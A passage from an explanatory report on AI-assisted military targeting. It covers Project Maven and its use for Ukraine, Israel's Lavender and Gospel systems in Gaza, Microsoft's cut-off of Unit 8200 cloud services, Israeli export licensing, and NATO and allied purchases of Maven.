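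Enforcement is difficult even where the law is clear. Brockmann points out that exporters nearly always send algorithms, data and models electronically, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect. Investigators may need digital forensic audits to prove a violation, and some researchers and small companies do not realise they are exporters. He recommends clearer guidance on the legal tests, new list entries for sensitive items such as facial recognition, and wider end-use controls for high-risk destinations and users. Wider end-use controls would do most to reach fusion platforms, because an authority could act on evidence about a police force without showing that the software was built for repression.

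## Targeting software shared with Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Export licences mattered little to the targeting help that the United States gave Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. US personnel in Germany used software, including an early version of the Maven Smart System, to find Russian forces. They sent the locations to Ukrainian officers but kept the software themselves. Ukraine also received software directly from Palantir and other companies, and built its own battlefield system.

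### From drone video to a targeting map

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It exempts the project from freedom of information requests and classifies its budget. Most of what outsiders know comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who conducted hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book *Project Maven*.

Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project until late 2021, began with computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. Special operators in Somalia received the first version in 2017, found it useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explained that the program examined each video frame separately,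 so its labels flickered on and off, and that it marked far too many objects. After a specialist helped the operators adjust it, the program spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the analysts had missed, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Google supplied some of the early software. Its employees protested in 2018, and the company let its contract end in 2019. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, with another firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in 2020 and stopped the work.

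Cukor had also wanted Google to build a digital map on which an officer could click a detected object to get its coordinates. He took the idea to Palantir, whose software he had helped introduce in Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years to extend the system to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

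### The steps from detection to strike

The table shows the steps a target passes through in the system. It draws on CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), which is based partly on unpublished Palantir documents, and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a box around a possible target in satellite images or drone video | Confirm or reject the label |
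| Fusion | Shows reports from many sensors on one map, with the positions of friendly forces | Compare sources for the same place |
| Target nomination | Moves the selected object into a list for possible attack | Remove unlawful or invalid targets and rank the rest |
| Weapon matching | Ranks available weapons by factors such as distance, time to strike and fuel | Choose one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse the strike |
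| Damage assessment | Shows the site after the strike and stores the result | Judge the damage |

US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The sources used in Ukraine included social media posts, which the Americans used partly to see where local support for the fight against Russia was weakening. Newer versions also include large language models, which can search documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

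Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Using one system removes copying mistakes, but it also leaves fewer chances for another person to notice an error. Manson told Hendrix that her reporting in 2023 and 2024 found six points in the process that had involved people. The software was replacing people at three and leaving a person as supervisor at one. An officer described approving the program's findings in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a human decision at every step.

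### Accuracy and speed

Accuracy depended heavily on the place and the weather. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in 2017, a week after combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. This may not conflict with the finding that most detections in Somalia were wrong, because the two figures may measure different things. When the objects a program looks for are rare, most of its detections can be wrong even if it seldom mislabels an object, as with the police alerts in the Varga example.

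Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps, and that its rate fell below 30% in snow. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson said that the first algorithms used in Ukraine in 2022 could not cope with snow or tanks. The Maven team gathered more satellite images and asked companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the Russian column heading for Kyiv.

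The speed figures come mostly from exercises or from officials. In late 2020, soldiers and Marines practised finding an inflatable tank in satellite images and sending its location to a missile unit. This took more than 12 hours, and later exercises cut the time to under a minute, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could match the efficiency of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study relied largely on interviews with people who had built or used the system, and it gives no error rate for either group.

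Army leaders also hoped that units would make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. In a 20-person cell with one person handling each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system later went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it used language models. CSIS attributes a similar fivefold increase to an anonymous official quoted in Manson's book, so both accounts may come from the same source.

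The most recent official figures on Maven come from the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official put the number of users at over 100,000, twice as many as in January. These figures do not show how many strikes hit the right place. In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary US inquiry had linked a deadly strike on an Iranian girls' school to out-of-date target data.

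### "Points of interest"

In February 2022 the Pentagon sent more than 300 people from the 18th Airborne Corps to the US Army's headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany. Ukrainian generals visited the next month, and American and allied officers then set up a centre there to find Russian forces, rank them by importance and pass their locations to Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study (Jones 2026), gives the fullest account of how the rules changed. Much of its account of Wiesbaden relies on a *New York Times* investigation by Adam Entous published in March 2025.

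The Americans called a Russian position on the ground a "point of interest" and an aircraft or other airborne threat a "track of interest". They sent points over a secure system, starting with one stationary point as a test. Jones says the Ukrainians received coordinates and a priority level. Kraus adds that packages often included elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps sent 70 points with Maven's help, and its daily record was 267.

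The wording had a legal purpose. A state that becomes a party to a war exposes its own forces to lawful attack, and the Biden administration did not want to give Russia grounds to say that the United States had joined the war in Ukraine. Government lawyers and scholars distinguished between supplying intelligence and helping decide what to strike. By avoiding the word "target", officials could say that they had supplied only information and that Ukraine had chosen what to attack.

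The distinction is weaker in law than the careful wording suggests. According to Jones, few people argued that giving the location of a threatening Russian position differed legally from deciding to target it. Some scholars thought the help amounted to a use of force, but a lawful one, because the UN Charter allows states to help a country defend itself. On that view, the United States could justify its help without the careful wording, though it could still have become a party to the war.

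As the attacker, Ukraine was responsible for verifying that each target was military, but the Americans withheld the sources and methods behind each point to keep them from Russia. The task force in Anbar had a similar problem when staff removed the origins of sensitive reports, which left readers unable to judge them. Ukrainian units could sometimes check a target with a drone, but this was harder far behind the front.

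### How the limits moved

The Biden administration relaxed its rules as the war went on. The dates below come from Jones.

| Date | What the United States allowed |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Intelligence reached Ukraine within 30 to 60 minutes of US agencies receiving it, with legal limits on targeting information |
| April 2022 | Intelligence for attacks on Russian forces in occupied Donbas and Crimea, but none for attacks inside Russia |
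| October 2022 | Locations of ships beyond Crimea's territorial waters, and CIA help with drone attacks on the port of Sevastopol |
| May 2024 | Ukrainian use of US weapons against forces just across the Russian border from Kharkiv |
| September 2024 | CIA help, under a special exception, with an attack on an arms depot at Toropets in Russia |

The White House also barred sharing the locations of Russia's most senior leaders, such as the chief of its armed forces.

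Ukraine did not always tell the Americans what it would do with the information. In April 2022, US officers on a routine call identified a ship as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine then sank it without warning the Americans. American officials were angry and worried about Russia's response, but kept sharing ships' locations.

For some later attacks, the Americans did much more than supply a location, and it is hard to describe their help as information alone. US and British officers oversaw strikes on Crimea, from the choice of coordinates to the missiles' flight paths. Before Ukraine launched its drones at the Toropets depot, CIA officers described the depot's weak points, calculated how many drones Ukraine would need and plotted their routes.

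### Palantir and other companies in Ukraine

Palantir also worked for Ukraine directly. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022, and the company began supplying software, free at first. *Time* magazine reported in February 2024 that more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using it. The military used it to combine satellite images, drone video and reports from the ground and give commanders options for attack. Civilian agencies used it for tasks such as planning mine clearance and gathering evidence of war crimes.

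Other companies made similar offers. Microsoft valued its free support at more than $400 million by November 2022. Clearview AI, a US company that compares faces with billions of photographs taken from the internet, gave Ukraine free access in March 2022. Officials used it to identify dead soldiers, prisoners and suspected infiltrators. By late 2023, according to *Time*, more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies had used it to identify over 230,000 Russians. That figure counts matches, including any false ones, which could endanger people stopped at checkpoints.

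Supplying the software for free also helped the companies, which could improve their products in a major war and advertise the results. As in New Orleans, it meant there was no ordinary purchase contract that might have shown outsiders what the software did and on what terms it was supplied.

### Delta, Ukraine's own system

Ukraine also developed its own software. Delta, its main battlefield information system, began with Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who started building drones and software after Russia's 2014 attack. Soldiers, drone crews and informants report what they see, and users view a shared map of enemy and friendly forces on ordinary computers, tablets and phones. Later additions include secure messaging and live drone video.

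Ukraine's government approved Delta for military use in February 2023 and allowed it to run on cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles could not easily reach them. Delta's wide access made it easier to attack through its users. In December 2022 Ukraine's cyber emergency team warned that attackers were using a hijacked defence ministry email account to try to trick Delta users into installing malware.

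The defence ministry also uses Avengers, an AI program that marks vehicles in drone video. Officials told Reuters in 2024 that it spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The same tank may appear on several days, so the total does not show how many separate vehicles the program found.

Ukraine also uses video from strikes to reward drone units. A unit uploads proof of a hit, receives points and exchanges them for equipment. In late 2025 the government raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12, and set a higher reward for taking a prisoner. Video makes results harder to invent than they were under the Phoenix quotas. But commanders still have a reason to choose targets that earn points, so the point values can influence which people and vehicles crews attack.

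### Data and trainers go abroad

Russia's invasion turned Ukraine from a recipient of targeting help into a supplier. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews and had stored about two million hours of it by December 2024, according to Reuters. Developers want such footage because it shows vehicles under camouflage, in bad weather and from the angles at which drones attack.

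In January 2026 Ukraine's defence technology agency, Brave1, opened a "Dataroom" that runs on Palantir software. Approved Ukrainian companies can train AI models there, beginning with models that recognise Russian attack drones in flight. In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, also offered battlefield data to allied countries. He said partners would train models on millions of labelled images without direct access to Ukraine's sensitive databases.

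Such a platform can keep the raw video in Ukraine, but a partner that takes home a model trained on it gets much of the data's military value. Ukraine can close the partner's account, but this does not erase what the model has learned. The footage also shows soldiers and sometimes civilians, who have no practical way to object to its use.

Ukrainian specialists have also travelled abroad. At an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, a team of about ten Ukrainians used Delta while playing the enemy. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that they had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in half a day and carried out 30 other simulated strikes. That autumn, Ukrainian troops went to Denmark to share their methods for stopping drones. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Zelensky said 201 Ukrainian military experts were in the Middle East and the Gulf to help defend against Iranian drones. Most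 of this was air defence training, but the skills involved, such as finding objects, combining sensor data and directing a weapon, also apply to offensive strikes.

### How much difference the software made

The strongest praise for Maven comes from people who used or built it. According to David's *Command & Deploy*, another review of Manson's book, Ukraine combined Maven's information with newly delivered HIMARS rocket launchers in summer 2022 to hit ammunition stores and command posts far behind the front. A Ukrainian officer told Manson that the 2023 upgrades, which helped to find moving missile launchers and radars, had a "huge" effect.

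These accounts are credible, but they cannot separate Maven's contribution from that of the rockets. Ukraine also had its own drones and spies, signals intelligence from the Baltic states and eight years of Western training. Jones reports that observers credit American intelligence as a whole, rather than Maven specifically, with helping in the battle for Sievierodonetsk in 2022 and the defence of Kharkiv in 2024. Maven had improved by the time of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, but better information about targets was not enough to overcome minefields and shortages of aircraft and ammunition, and the offensive failed to break through Russian defences in the south.

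In February 2023 Karp said that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he gave no figures that would let anyone check. Evidence from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, suggests a smaller role for Palantir by early 2025. Its researchers estimated that short-range drones were causing 60% to 70% of the damage and losses to Russian equipment. Their crews often find targets with the drones' cameras or through Delta. American software was probably more important for distant and valuable targets such as depots, headquarters and air defences.

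In March 2025, the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on Zelensky. The American satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US imagery service. Ukrainian forces were losing ground in Russia's Kursk region at the time, but Russia had begun its attack there before the pause and was already threatening their supply road, so the loss cannot show how much the intelligence mattered. The pause more clearly shows that the supplier of a hosted service can withdraw it within days, for reasons unrelated to how the recipient has used it.

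### What Ukraine promised, and who could check

In July 2023 US officials said that Ukraine had agreed in writing not to fire American cluster munitions into towns and to record where it used them. Neither government has published similar terms for the points of interest sent to Ukraine. Most of the known restrictions limited which locations the Americans could send, rather than what Ukraine could do with them.

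The Americans had more control over HIMARS. Officers at Wiesbaden reviewed Ukrainian target lists and advised where to put the launchers and when to fire. According to the *Times* investigation, crews also needed an electronic key card that the Americans could deactivate. The Americans had no similar lock to stop Ukraine from using coordinates with its own missiles or drones. Ukraine later struck Russian oil refineries and early-warning radars despite American concern, and the United States kept sharing intelligence.

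Investigators could in principle check individual strikes afterwards. Manson points out that Maven tags its data, which could let them trace what its users saw before a decision. But for a Ukrainian strike, they would need classified records from both countries, because the Americans hold the record of how they found the location, while Ukraine knows what its own officers checked and why they fired. American weapons inspectors in Ukraine look for launchers and missiles and do not review the choice of targets.

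## Israel: targeting in Gaza, cloud suppliers and exports, 2021 to 2026

Israel built its own targeting software and rented storage and AI services from American companies to support it. Ukraine, by contrast, received targets found with software that the Americans kept. Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths by the end of 2025.

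### Lavender and Gospel

Lavender suggests people as targets, while Gospel suggests buildings. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call.

According to those officers, the software learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then looked for similar features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Nobody has published the list of features. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who then headed Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, describes a similar machine. Its examples of features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, which many people in a war zone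 do for innocent reasons.

No fixed threshold is public either. One officer said the number of people marked kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and peaked at 37,000. When the definition was broad, the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

The army started to rely on the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list had only a loose connection to an armed group or none. The true number could be higher. Another officer said the training data had included civil defence workers, and if the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted them as correct. The check also could not show who was carrying a phone on the day of a strike. The officers described mistakes over shared names and phones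 that had passed to someone else, the same kinds of error that killed Zabet Amanullah in Afghanistan.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name in the early weeks, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The same list would take more than 12,000 hours at the 20 minutes per alert assumed in the Varga example.

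A third program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their homes. Some strikes came hours later, after the target had left, and killed families. For a low-ranking militant, the army reportedly accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths, as Fortune (2024) also recounts.

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is the better documented of the two in that the army has described it publicly. The army wrote on its website in November 2023 that Gospel automatically extracts intelligence and recommends targets, which an analyst then compares with his or her own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 per year before then, and that the army attacked half of them. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using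 AI to target thousands in Gaza* called it "a mass assassination factory". Neither the army nor its critics have published an error rate for Gospel.

### The military's account

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) reports that the military rejects "outright" the claim that it has any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

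The denial is hard to reconcile with a talk that the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, which *The Guardian* later reported. He said his team started from known members of a group, looked at their close contacts, calculated features, ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions. The army and its critics therefore agree that analysts reviewed the results, but disagree about how carefully. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute, suggests that trust in the machine, pressure to approve more targets and fatigue could lead analysts to hurry their reviews.

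No outsider has examined the software or its logs, and Abraham's sources are anonymous, though their motives differ. In GIJN's interview *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham says some are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything the army has done is justified. *The New York Times* found in December 2024, through its own interviews, that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the army acknowledged changing its rules. The existence of a scoring tool and the higher tolerance for civilian deaths therefore have good support, while the 20-second reviews and the 10% error rate still depend on the six officers' accounts.

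Figures on who died are also disputed. In August 2025, +972, Local Call and *The Guardian* reported on a classified Israeli database that named 47,653 people as active members of the two groups' armed wings. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The military called the figures incorrect. The database would miss fighters whom Israel had never identified or whose deaths it had not confirmed, and it does not show which of the dead Lavender had marked.

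### Foreign technology behind the war

Foreign companies supplied general services that the Israeli military could use alongside its own programs. As far as public evidence shows, they did not build Lavender or Gospel. The table separates what companies or governments have confirmed from what reporters have learned through leaks and unnamed officials.

| Supplier | Confirmed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
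| Microsoft | Cloud storage, AI services including translation, and professional services for the defence ministry | Unit 8200 stored millions of intercepted calls and used them to plan strikes |
| OpenAI | Says it has no partnership with the Israeli military | The military used its models through Microsoft's cloud |
| Google and Amazon | Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government since 2021 | Military units stored data with Amazon and used Google's AI tools |
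| Palantir | A January 2024 agreement to support the defence ministry's "war-related missions" | Israel used its software against Hezbollah's leaders in Lebanon in 2024 |

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the October attack. An intelligence officer said a translation program had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, which can refer to a payment or to the grip of a grenade launcher. An error like this could make a conversation about money look like one about weapons, and an analyst who read only the Hebrew would have no way to notice.

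Unit 8200 also built its own language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations, +972 Magazine reported in March 2025. Such a model needs large amounts of stored speech.

Palantir's agreement came after its founders Peter Thiel and Alex Karp visited Israel. Neither side has published the contract or said which units use the software. Palantir says it has no connection to Lavender or Gospel and is proud to support other Israeli defence work. The report about Lebanon comes from Michael Steinberger's 2025 biography of Karp. The partnership is established, but a specific role for Palantir in choosing targets in Gaza remains an allegation.

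### What led Microsoft to act

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published with *The Guardian* and Local Call on 6 August 2025, draws on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. It reports that Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area for Unit 8200 within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

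Before Unit 8200 used Azure, its servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Azure let it store the calls of millions of people, and its internal goal was "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though the documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

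Some sources said the project had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, but another officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and had no good reason, it searched the stored calls for one. Three sources said the unit had used the material to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, that the work concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

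Microsoft (2025) announced in May that a first review of its Israeli contracts, based on documents and interviews with dozens of employees, had found "no evidence" that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. Fortune noted that the company did not name the outside firm involved or release its report. After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

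Covington had earlier investigated AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company in which Microsoft invested in 2019. The team, led by former US attorney general Eric Holder, examined claims that AnyVision's product supported mass surveillance in the West Bank. It confirmed that the product was used at border crossings but did not substantiate the claim of mass surveillance. Microsoft still sold its stake in 2020, because a minority investor has little control over how a company's customers use its products.

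### What Microsoft could see and what it cut

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the second review in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on 25 September 2025. Under a rule that Microsoft had set itself, investigators did not open the customer's files and instead read the company's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages. These records confirmed parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not reach.

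Microsoft could therefore see how much storage a customer used, where, and which services it ran, but not whether a file held an intercepted call. It also could not see software on the ministry's own servers or work on other companies' clouds. Much of the evidence that persuaded Microsoft in September was probably already in its records in May, when the first review found nothing. The difference in September was that journalists had told it which unit and which data centre to look at.

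Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions used by one unit of the defence ministry, including some storage and AI services. Microsoft could do this without a court order or government decision because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Export authorities had no comparable power, since remote use of a cloud service generally falls outside licensing. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel and the rest of its business with the ministry. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms.

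The cut-off came too late to recover the data. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved its files out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in a 2022 opinion, among the documents +972 described, that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, but it was a company that imposed the restriction, under its own contract.

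### What followed in 2026

Critics wanted Microsoft to go further. In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), several groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) reports that in December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks.

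The inquiry then turned to Microsoft's own staff. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that investigators visited the Israeli office in spring 2026 and examined work for other military units. They questioned the office's head, Alon Haimovich, over claims that local managers had not been open with headquarters about how the ministry used the company's systems. Haimovich and several governance managers left in May, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was "stepping down", and praised the subsidiary's growth. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by former employees, accused the company of trying to bury the matter, according to The National.

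In June 2026 Microsoft closed the review. It said Covington's findings had not changed and promised five improvements, including stronger checks before it signs national security contracts, a way for staff to report concerns anonymously, and changes to how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States. Microsoft did not explain why the clearances mattered, but an employee whose clearance forbids discussing a project cannot easily warn headquarters about it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that Microsoft's final account does not mention the staff departures.

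The cut-off also had a drawback that campaigners had not discussed. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported on the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had given the FBI six recordings of calls on phone lines said to be his. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israel had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the accounts that held them. The defence asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies, and no ruling was known by mid-October.

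If the filing is accurate, it is strong evidence that Israeli agencies kept recorded calls on Microsoft's servers, despite what the military said in August 2025. It also conflicts with reports that Unit 8200 made extra backups before the cut-off, or at least shows that those backups were incomplete. A supplier that plans to enforce such terms could agree in advance on a sealed copy for courts that neither the company nor the military could use for anything else.

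### How other suppliers responded

Google said Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. It dismissed about 50 employees after protests against the contract in April 2024, and in February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. Amazon said little, while Palantir publicly defended its work for Israel. The Norwegian investor Storebrand sold its Palantir shares in 2024 over concerns about human rights in the occupied territories.

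The companies' contracts also differ. In October 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported, from leaked Israeli government documents, that the Nimbus agreement bars Google and Amazon from cutting off Israeli agencies even if those agencies break the companies' terms of use. If a foreign court secretly orders either company to hand over Israeli data, the company must reportedly signal this to Israel by paying it a sum based on the court's country dialling code, such as 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

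Those terms would prevent Google and Amazon from doing what Microsoft did. According to Globes, Israeli defence units moved much of their cloud work to the two companies in the months before May 2026 and left Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. The ministry's Microsoft contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, probably on a smaller scale.

Other suppliers could therefore take Microsoft's place, as Landasoft took IBM's in Xinjiang, but the unit still had to move an enormous archive quickly and apparently lost some of it. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that companies should judge such contracts by international human rights standards and make extra checks in conflict zones, rather than rely on their lawyers to defend them afterwards. Those checks are much less useful to a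 supplier that has signed away its right to suspend service, because it cannot act on what it finds.

### Selling what the army has used

Israel also supplies surveillance tools to other states. Its defence exports reached a record $14.8 billion in 2024, about half of it from missiles, rockets and air defence. Defence minister Israel Katz attributed the record to the military's successes against Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran.

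Companies often advertise their products as "combat-proven". The journalist Antony Loewenstein argues in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) that the occupied territories serve as a testing ground and showroom for such products. Buyers can learn a lot from a missile interceptor's record in war, since people can see whether it hits the rocket. They can learn much less from the record of software that identifies people, because an army can count the software's matches without knowing how many were wrong.

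*The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Unit 8200 had used facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight, together with Google Photos, to identify people in Gaza from crowds and drone video. Intelligence officers said the program had wrongly marked some civilians as wanted militants. Soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint after such a match, and he says they beat him before his release. Corsight could truthfully tell a foreign police force that an army had used its product in a war without mentioning these errors.

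Methods spread through exchanges as well as sales. Since the early 2000s, American Jewish organisations, including the Anti-Defamation League, have taken several hundred senior US police officers to Israel for seminars of a week or two, mainly on counterterrorism. Campaigners blame these trips for harsher policing at home, and in 2018 the city council of Durham, North Carolina, barred its police from military-style exchanges. Brief visits by a few commanders are weak evidence that ordinary officers changed their behaviour.

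The link to one intelligence programme is firmer. The Associated Press reported in 2011 that a CIA officer working with the New York police had told colleagues he borrowed the idea for mapping the city's Muslim communities from Israeli methods in the West Bank. A police commander testified in 2012 that the mapping unit's work had produced no terrorism leads in six years. The Pentagon also sent a team to study Israel's tactics after the 2014 Gaza war, including its measures to limit civilian casualties.

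### The defence ministry's licences

A 2007 law requires an Israeli company to get a licence from the defence ministry to market a controlled product abroad, and usually another to export it. Israel isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but uses its control lists, so a general fusion platform may not match any entry in Israel's controls either. The ministry also promotes defence exports through its own sales directorate, which gives it a reason to approve them.

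Israel has both tightened and loosened its export rules. In 2016 it dropped a plan for cyber controls broader than those of the Wassenaar Arrangement after companies objected. In August 2019 Reuters reported that Israel had exempted some cyber products from the marketing licence for certain countries. In July 2020 a Tel Aviv court rejected a request, backed by Amnesty International, to cancel the export licence of NSO Group, which makes the phone spyware Pegasus. The court found that the petitioners had not proved their case and accepted that the defence ministry's checks were strict.

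Pressure from abroad led Israel to tighten its controls on cyber exports. In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that governments had chosen journalists, activists and politicians as possible targets for NSO's Pegasus spyware. The United States put NSO on the Entity List that November. Within weeks, according to the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist*, Israel's defence ministry cut the list of countries open to Israeli cyber companies from 102 to 37, removing Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

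In December 2021 the ministry also rewrote the declaration that buyers of cyber and intelligence systems must sign. Buyers now promise to use the system only against terrorism and serious crime, and the declaration states that criticising a government is not in itself terrorism. Israel can limit or disconnect the system if the buyer breaks this promise. This is similar to what Microsoft did, except that a government holds the power to disconnect. The ministry publishes no record of checks or disconnections, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has used this power.

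Earlier promises give some reason for doubt. Eitay Mack, an Israeli lawyer who has challenged arms sales in court, argued in +972 Magazine in 2023 that Israel had kept selling to repressive governments after claiming to have stopped. His strongest recent example is Myanmar, where Israel said it had ended defence exports after a 2017 court case over the army's attacks on the Rohingya minority. But Reuters reported in January 2023 that the Israeli company Cognyte had won an order in December 2020 for a system to intercept calls and messages at a state-owned phone company. The army seized power a month after the order. Reuters could not establish whether the system was installed.

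Companies have also acted on their own. Cellebrite, whose tools copy data from locked phones, suspended some customers in Serbia in February 2025, after Amnesty International found that police had used its product on journalists and activists. As with Microsoft, outside investigators found the misuse first. Some Israeli specialists now work outside the ministry's licensing system. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, built the spyware group Intellexa around companies in Greece and other European countries. The United States imposed sanctions on him in March 2024.

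## Allied governments buy Maven, 2025 to 2026

Israel's defence ministry reserves the right to disconnect foreign customers who misuse Israeli companies' surveillance systems. When Poland bought the Maven Smart System in November 2026, its government wanted a guarantee that nobody abroad could disconnect the system. By then, NATO and Britain had bought from Palantir, and several other European governments had decided not to or were looking for ways to stop using its software.

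### NATO and the national contracts

The NATO Communications and Information Agency completed its purchase of a NATO version of Maven on 25 March 2025. The agency said the purchase took six months from the first statement of the alliance's needs, making it one of the fastest in its history. General Markus Laubenthal, chief of staff at NATO's military headquarters, said the system would "accelerate decision-making", according to *Palantir's Grip on Europe Could Be Deadly, Here Is Why*, a critical commentary.

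NATO bought Maven for its own commands, so members that want it for their national forces need separate contracts. In September 2025 Britain announced a partnership in which Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. That December the defence ministry gave Palantir a £240.6 million contract without competition, using a national security exemption.

| Buyer | Channel | Users | Known terms on data and control |
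|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, March 2025 | Commercial contract, price not published | Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations | Not published |
| Britain, December 2025 | Commercial contract, £240.6 million | Defence ministry and armed forces | Must work with the Palantir systems of NATO and allies |
| Poland, November 2026 | Commercial contract, about $300 million | Six military commands | Army holds the data, keys and servers |

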